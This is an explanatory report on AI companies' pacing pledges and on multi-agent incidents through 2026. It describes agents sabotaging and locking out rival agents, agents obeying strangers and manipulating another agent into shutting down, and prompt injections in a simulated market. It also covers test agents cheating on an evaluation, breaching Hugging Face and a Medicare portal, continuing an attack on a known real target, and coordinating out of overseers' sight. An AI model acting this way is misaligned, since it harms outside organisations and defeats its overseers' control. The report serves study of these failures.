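1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
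2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought companies might withhold new capabilities from the public but did not expect research itself to slow. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. Apart from Altman's promise, these replies required little of the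 people who made them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that it was still unclear at the start of December whether the pause had ended.

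On 30 November, Anthropic announced it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and safety work had not progressed enough by January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

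Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough for AI to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

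A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

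Google apparently kept up its pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Whether pauses made alone contradict the race model

In the version of the race model where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team gives up part of its lead for safety. Anthropic's delay fits this. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay takes up a large part of a typical lead but need not use it all. The delay would be harder to explain if Anthropic had been behind, or if it had kept waiting while competitors overtook it.

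OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own security. A company in that position has reasons to stop that are not in the model, such as lawsuits, angry customers and the risk that another incident will bring stricter regulation. Its pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do for safety alone.

Even a pause by one team alone can make sense in the model if rivals can see it and believe it. Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate this case, but their assumptions allow it. The example is the same two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, except that team A commits to complete safety before team B chooses.

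| Team A's safety | Team B's safety | A succeeds | B succeeds | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5, because B doesn't believe A | 12.5% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| 1 | 0.82, B's best reply | 33% | 54% | 12% |

If B doesn't believe the commitment, A halves its own chance of success and barely reduces the danger. If B does believe it, B can stay ahead while taking smaller risks, so it raises its own safety. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and even A does better than in the original race. But B gains more, so each team would prefer the other to go first.

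This makes verification more important than the length of a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can confirm the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Meanwhile, it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. These embedded evaluators could answer part of the objection, but a competitor would also have to trust METR's reports enough to slow down.

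In the race model, revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters. OpenAI has decided to reveal this kind of information by publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which it considers its closest measure of a model's general intelligence. Information about safety differs because proof that a rival is taking precautions gives a team room to take more of its own.

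In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks that competition can also reward safety directly, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Here, competition for skilled employees pushes companies towards stronger safeguards rather than weaker ones. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he concedes that leading the field gives a company more influence but also speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that careful building will turn out well without really arguing for it.

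Both companies also ask for rules that bind their competitors, as they would if the race model were roughly right. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that progress needs shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind. Amodei believes only a law can make every company comply. An established company might also want such a law for selfish reasons, since smaller competitors may struggle to afford the required tests. Support for regulation is therefore weaker evidence of concern about safety than a pause that costs the company money.

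The pauses up to December 2026 show that competition leaves companies some room for caution, but not that a company would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test of this if, by then, its safety work is unfinished and Google or OpenAI has taken the lead.

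## Agents with different instructions in one workspace or market

Competing developers know who their rivals are and can negotiate over rules, but the agents that run on their models often know much less about who they are dealing with. An agent may notice that someone keeps undoing its work without knowing whether it is a person or a program, or what instructions they have. Most evidence on such encounters comes from laboratories, though in some experiments agents traded real goods or used real email accounts.

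### Three agents and one server

The August 2026 study that included the pricing game described earlier also tested agents with incompatible instructions. Anthropic based this experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python software, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. Each worked on its own virtual machine, while the software ran on a fourth that all three could change. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

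Such a situation tends to escalate. Suppose three agents each reinstall their own version six times an hour, at random moments. Each version then runs a third of the time. If one agent doubles its rate, its version runs half the time, so the others have a reason to speed up too. Once all three have doubled their rate, each version is back to a third, and the reinstalls interrupt the service 36 times an hour instead of 18. This is the Tullock contest again, except that an agent can also end it by shutting the others out.

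Anthropic asked the agents only to translate a program, but every model it tested soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. The agents disabled one another's accounts, disguised their own code as a rival's and wrote scripts that kept stopping one another's programs.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent takes away the others' access |
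| Passivity | All but one of the agents refuse to take part |
| Truce | All agents agree on a solution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on when time runs out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents wrote one another apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in.

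The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one of its agents locked the others out and only later restored their access and made peace. On a company's live system, the lockout might already have done damage by then.

A truce also doesn't guarantee that the owners get what they want. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their own users' instructions, though this was better than endless sabotage. Asking a human leaves the decision to give up an instruction with the people who gave it.

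### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also get in one another's way even when their goals are compatible. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per job. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled, so these figures are a better measure of wasted requests than of lost work.

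Part of the trouble was that the agents thought alike. In a crowd of people, some would try once a minute, some would come back later and a few would give up. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to find the same solution at the same moment. Anthropic saw this repeatedly:

- When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
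- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- Told to make something impressive, over half of a group built one of two things, a program that simulates light rays or a compiler that can translate its own code. They could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

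In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Their similarity could have helped them, because two copies that always choose alike either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. To benefit, the agents would have had to realise this and act on it.

Some of these collisions have simple remedies. Devices on computer networks have long waited a random time before trying again, so that they don't all retry at once. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

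Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes. It still expects them to act more alike than people would. In tests by Kim and colleagues, accurate models from different companies often agreed on wrong answers, which supports that expectation.

### Why ability did not reliably bring coordination

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups received only a request to form teams, some received a list of roles, and some had a chief executive. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

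The models failed in different ways. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the game because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still finished most of its changes, even though Anthropic's Mythos models are more capable.

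Coordination was easier when the agents didn't depend on one another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266, compared with 21 for agents that searched separately. But the group used about four times as much text, and half of the flaws it found were in places the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents used about the same amount of text per flaw.

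More capable models did better when the task was to judge information. In one test, each agent in a group of four held some facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong answer. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the information reduced accuracy even in the best groups.

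To resolve the conflict over the server, an agent had to consider that the other agents might have instructions of their own, and then be willing to stop pursuing its own. Greater skill helps with the first but can work against the second, because a skilled agent can also take over a server more quickly. Anthropic observes that all its models know in the abstract that other parties have their own incentives, but the models do not habitually act on this without a reminder.

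The results suggest that a developer can't count on its next model to cooperate better merely because it is more capable. They don't show that greater ability makes agents more hostile. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the study, made the most truces. Newer models also differ from older ones in training as well as ability, and the experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

These results may not carry over to agents from different companies, because every conflict over the server was between copies of a single Claude model. When a Mythos 5 agent proposed a truce, the agents that received it had the same inclinations. An agent that made the same offer to one that behaves like Opus 4.6 might lose the server. But a mixed group might collide less often in a queue.

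### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a much less controlled setting. They gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The Kimi and Claude agents used separate chat servers, so the main exchanges between agents were again between copies of one model.

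Each agent had an owner, but the agents often obeyed whoever was asking. One researcher obtained a list of 124 emails from Ash, someone else's agent, by claiming to be short of time. Most of the emails had nothing to do with that researcher.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special instructions. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but after each refusal the researcher kept rewording the instructions until Ash complied. On one holiday, Ash sent manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, to get it to shut down. Ash also passed the link to a third agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence an agent that had never agreed to the rules.

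Agents passed on useful knowledge in the same way. Doug, one of the Claude agents, taught the other, Mira, how to download research papers from a site that blocked many automated visitors. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher's request to move a file looked like an attempt to explore their systems. Mira promised to refuse such requests, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the promise in Mira's memory files.

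Agreement between agents could also be misleading. Doug and Mira both received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim and congratulated each other, but they had checked it by asking the chat account that the email described as stolen. A thief could have given the same reassuring answer, and the second agent's agreement added no evidence because it relied on the same check.

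A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a new question, and the two went on to design a system for coordinating their work. The preprint of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The project's web version, which links to the chat logs, reports that it lasted about one hour, after which the agents ended the scheduled tasks that kept it going. The shorter figure looks more reliable. Sixty thousand tokens is roughly the length of a short novel, which isn't much for nine days of constant conversation. The difference matters because agents that stop by themselves after an hour are far less troublesome than agents that run until their owner notices.

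Owners could also misread these exchanges. Before the planned test, the owner of two agents thought they were stuck in an endless conversation and took Flux down in a panic. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

In one case, the agent Ash disabled its own email program to try to delete a secret that a researcher had entrusted to it, then wrote about this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the researcher's password, although she had approved the deletion.

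Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their cases show what can happen but not how often. They also gave strangers direct access to the agents, against the guidance for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran them. Following that guidance would prevent some of these incidents, but it would also prevent some of the contact with other people's agents that makes an agent useful.

### The advantage of the first offer

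In a market, agents have to deal with strangers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents represent customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask about prices and services, and pay for the offer they choose. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

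A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement. The customer's gain is

value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the offer includes everything the customer wanted and 0 if anything is missing. The value is set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40. A suitable offer at $18 therefore brings a gain of $22, while an offer at $15 that lacks the required outdoor seating brings a loss of $15.

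When the agents could choose from the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But they and the other models tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. They chose the first offer between 60 and 100% of the time, and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold. GPT-4.1, when hiring contractors, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

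Taking the first offer does harm only if some offers are better than others. Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $18, $20 and $22, and their offers arrive in random order. An agent that always takes the first pays $20 on average, $2 more than if it had compared them. The cheapest restaurant also wins no more customers than the most expensive, so it has little reason to keep its price low and would do better to answer faster. If every restaurant then buys a faster system, the offers still arrive in random order, and all the restaurants have spent money without gaining an advantage over one another.

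When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that gains fell because unsuitable offers can arrive early and the models tend to accept the first offer they receive.

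Businesses could also manipulate some of the agents. When a restaurant hid false instructions in its own description, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent it all of their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The simulated agents never learned from past purchases. Real customers might switch to another agent after a few bad meals, but only if they found out that a better offer had existed.

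### Owners with stronger and weaker models

Customers may find that hard to judge, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with real people and belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then received $100 to spend and traded on the company's chat platform without consulting that person again. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that left a person with a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

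Anthropic ran three more versions of the same market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. Participants didn't know about this until the end.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About two more per person with Opus |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher with Opus |
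| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower with Opus |
| Average price, Opus selling to Opus | $18.63 |
| Average price, Opus selling to Haiku | $24.18 |
| Fairness of deals, from 1 to 7, with 4 as the fair middle | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The median item cost $12, so these differences are large. A person who made three sales and three purchases would be about $15 worse off with Haiku. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

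Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur by chance about one time in three, so 28 people are too few to tell indifference from a mild preference for Opus. Average fairness ratings can also mislead, because the scale runs from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and two unfair deals rated 1 and 7 average out to 4, the rating for a fair deal. It would still be unsurprising if people failed to notice, because someone whose agent sold a broken bicycle for $38 has no way of knowing that a better agent would have got $65, as happened in one comparison.

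One side's loss was the other's gain, so using a stronger model mostly moved money between colleagues. In a market of companies and consumers, those who can pay for better agents might take a little from everyone else in each transaction. Anthropic's volunteers all worked at the same company and had little reason to exploit one another, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size elsewhere.

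### Bargaining between different companies' models

Two other studies from 2026 had models from different developers bargain with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations over supplies between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal negotiators with the same private information.

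Such delay can cost both sides money. If a contract is worth £40 to a buyer and a supplier together, and loses 15% of its remaining value with each round after the first, an agreement in the third round is worth about £29. In the study, delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gain, depending on how costly waiting was.

Knowing which company made a model gave a more reliable prediction of who would gain from a negotiation than knowing how capable the model was. This complicates the lesson of Project Deal, where the stronger of two Anthropic models did better. A buyer choosing among different companies' models can't assume the most capable one will win. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results.

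The two experiments also differ on the effect of instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the level of patience set in an agent's instructions was the strongest single influence on how the two sides divided the gain. The best level depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. An owner may therefore tell an agent to hold out for a better price, but if the other owner does the same, both lose more through delay.

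In the MERIT study, models from the same family also made deals more often than models from different families, except for GPT-4o mini. Anthropic's all-Claude experiments may therefore overstate how readily groups of different models would resolve a conflict. But the bargaining studies are only a partial guide to the conflict over the server, because a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal, whereas only one of the three programming languages could win. A direct test would repeat the server experiment using a different company's model for each agent.

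## AI companies' test agents that entered other organisations' systems

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had left their test environments and entered the systems of organisations that, unlike the participants in the bargaining experiments, had not agreed to take part. The victims included a platform for AI developers, an Australian government agency and three organisations that Anthropic did not name.

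### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to the blogger Dubach, who summarised the company's report, the attack began on 9 July 2026. The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attack had come from its models.

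The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises the findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this cheating.

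Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing from the report that was important to their conclusions. But they had only six days on site, so their count of agents is probably more reliable than any explanation of the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. Its technical report lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. The company missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

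### The Medicare statistics portal

Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent, which was researching medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data.

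OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after that. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September.

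Officials also worried about publicity. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

The government's first account of the wider damage may have been too reassuring. Marles said that the agent's contact with three other public bodies' websites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". According to a later timeline in Information Age, the agent tried to get the Institute's non-public data. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

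### Three breaches and one testing company

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had contributed to a breach of a real organisation. Four of the six affected the same organisation.

All three breaches involved test environments from Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic run cybersecurity tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

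In the first case, Irregular had given an invented target company a name that matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company the model had not known about. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and continued.

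Anthropic considers these breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is a fair account of how the breaches started, since the models received false information about where they were, but it is less convincing as an explanation of Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

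Irregular's role shows how a fault at one supplier can harm organisations that have never dealt with it. The hospitals in the earlier example chose their scheduling program, but the companies that Claude attacked had no contract with Irregular or Anthropic. A shared testing company could also pass the same fault to several AI developers at once. Anthropic's account covers only its own tests, so it doesn't establish that this happened. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, so Irregular's role can't explain every incident of the summer.

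### Who noticed

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agents | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's, in tests with Irregular |
| When | 9 to 13 July | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | From April |
| Who suffered | Hugging Face | Services Australia | Three unnamed organisations |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July |
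| Who told whom | Hugging Face told the police and the public by 16 July, and OpenAI named itself on 21 July | OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, and the prime minister told the public on 24 September | Anthropic contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July |

Hugging Face is the only one of these five victims known to have independently noticed an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic found the other attacks by searching their old test records, which they did only after the Hugging Face attack became known. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if his company had not reported it.

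A developer that searches its old records pays for the search and may face complaints and lawsuits over what it finds, while the victims get a chance to repair their systems. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore search too little. OpenAI's review nevertheless covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so the table covers only a small part of what happened.

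Outsiders can't do this search because the developers hold the records. METR has collected 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or check investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

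### Claims and investigations up to December 2026

Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, but his company asked OpenAI to make up for the damage with complete records of the agents' actions and computing power worth $100 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither.

In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do, and wants a court order to prevent further hacking. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

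The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI's July announcement, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, so the attack on Hugging Face can't have been the original reason. But the inquiry now includes the incidents. In mid-October, the FTC issued legal demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws at about the same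 time.

Consumer law may not apply easily to these breaches, because the direct victims were companies and a government agency, none of which had bought anything from the developer as a consumer.

Kwon apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him admitting that the company's response was "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited to notify affected parties because it wanted to understand the facts first, but would now notify them even if its information was incomplete. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

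On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident but did not release the findings behind them. One recommendation is to "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator, and legislation could follow in 2027.

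OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty in Australia for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The police have not investigated whether it did, because they received no formal report of a crime. The government plans to give companies some protection from penalties if they report incidents in time. Developers would then risk less by looking for their own agents' mistakes.

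### Whether the group made the agents more dangerous

It is unclear whether the 1,200 agents in July would have behaved as badly alone. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe alone are often unsafe as a group. A group may resist correction even though each member accepts it, or have dangerous abilities that no member has. Anderson wrote the piece for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

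Anderson's clearest example is a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, and this got past both the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. A check on each task could miss a danger that was obvious when the tasks were viewed together.

He thinks being in a group influenced the agents in two ways during the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already attacking. Agents also used techniques that others had shared, and might have failed without them. OpenAI believes part of the cause was training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which made them more willing to defer to other agents.

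Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without authorisation. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of the model had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Because copies of one model may go wrong together, Anderson recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family.

He calls his claims about Hugging Face "somewhat speculative" and gives several reasons for doubt. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals. It isn't clear how much safety training the models had received. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted badly behaved agents more than it caused agents to behave badly.

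These doubts limit what we can conclude from the attack. If each agent was already unsafe on its own, the attack is not a case of safe agents forming an unsafe group, although the group may have made them more dangerous. A better test would be to run the same agents in a sealed simulation, with and without the message board, and count how many attacked a system outside their task. The November campaign fits Anderson's thesis better, but in that case people combined the agents on purpose.

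### Multiparty failures or failures of containment

The agents connected by the message board all belonged to OpenAI, so the company, like the retailer with a thousand warehouse robots, could have stopped the whole group. The attack was a multi-agent failure whose cause lay within one company. The damage to Hugging Face was an externality of OpenAI's tests.

The Medicare breach was simpler still, involving one agent, one developer and an old government portal with weak defences. The failure between organisations was in the reporting. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told the agency that could fix the portal, and it sent that report to an inbox the agency checked once a day.

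The breaches in Irregular's tests are the ones most plausibly caused by having more than one organisation involved. Anthropic and Irregular had the same goal, but each controlled part of the test and neither knew that the AI could reach the internet. When two companies share responsibility for a safety check, each can easily assume that the other has done it. But this was a misunderstanding between people, not a case of AI systems reacting to one another as the pricing programs on Amazon did. A single company running the whole test could have made the same mistake.

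Better containment would therefore have prevented most of the damage in all of these cases. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warning that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Some fixes are easy, though. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had clearly listed which systems it was allowed to attack.

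## Whether safe systems add up to a safe whole

Containment helps when agents do things their developers don't want, as they did in the summer of 2026. In the two-road example, each navigation company's system already serves it as intended, so there is no such fault to fix. Researchers call a system aligned if it does what its owner wants. They disagree about how much danger would remain if every system were aligned. Some expect competition between aligned systems to cause serious harm, possibly human extinction. Others think aligned systems would help their owners avoid that harm.

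### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines how competition could push people out of the economy:

1. Companies adopt software that takes over the work of managers, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anybody else. Critch calls this group the production web.
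3. They replace almost all their workers, with generous payoffs, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.
4. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts see no harm to consumers because prices are so low.
5. The companies no longer need to please people. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

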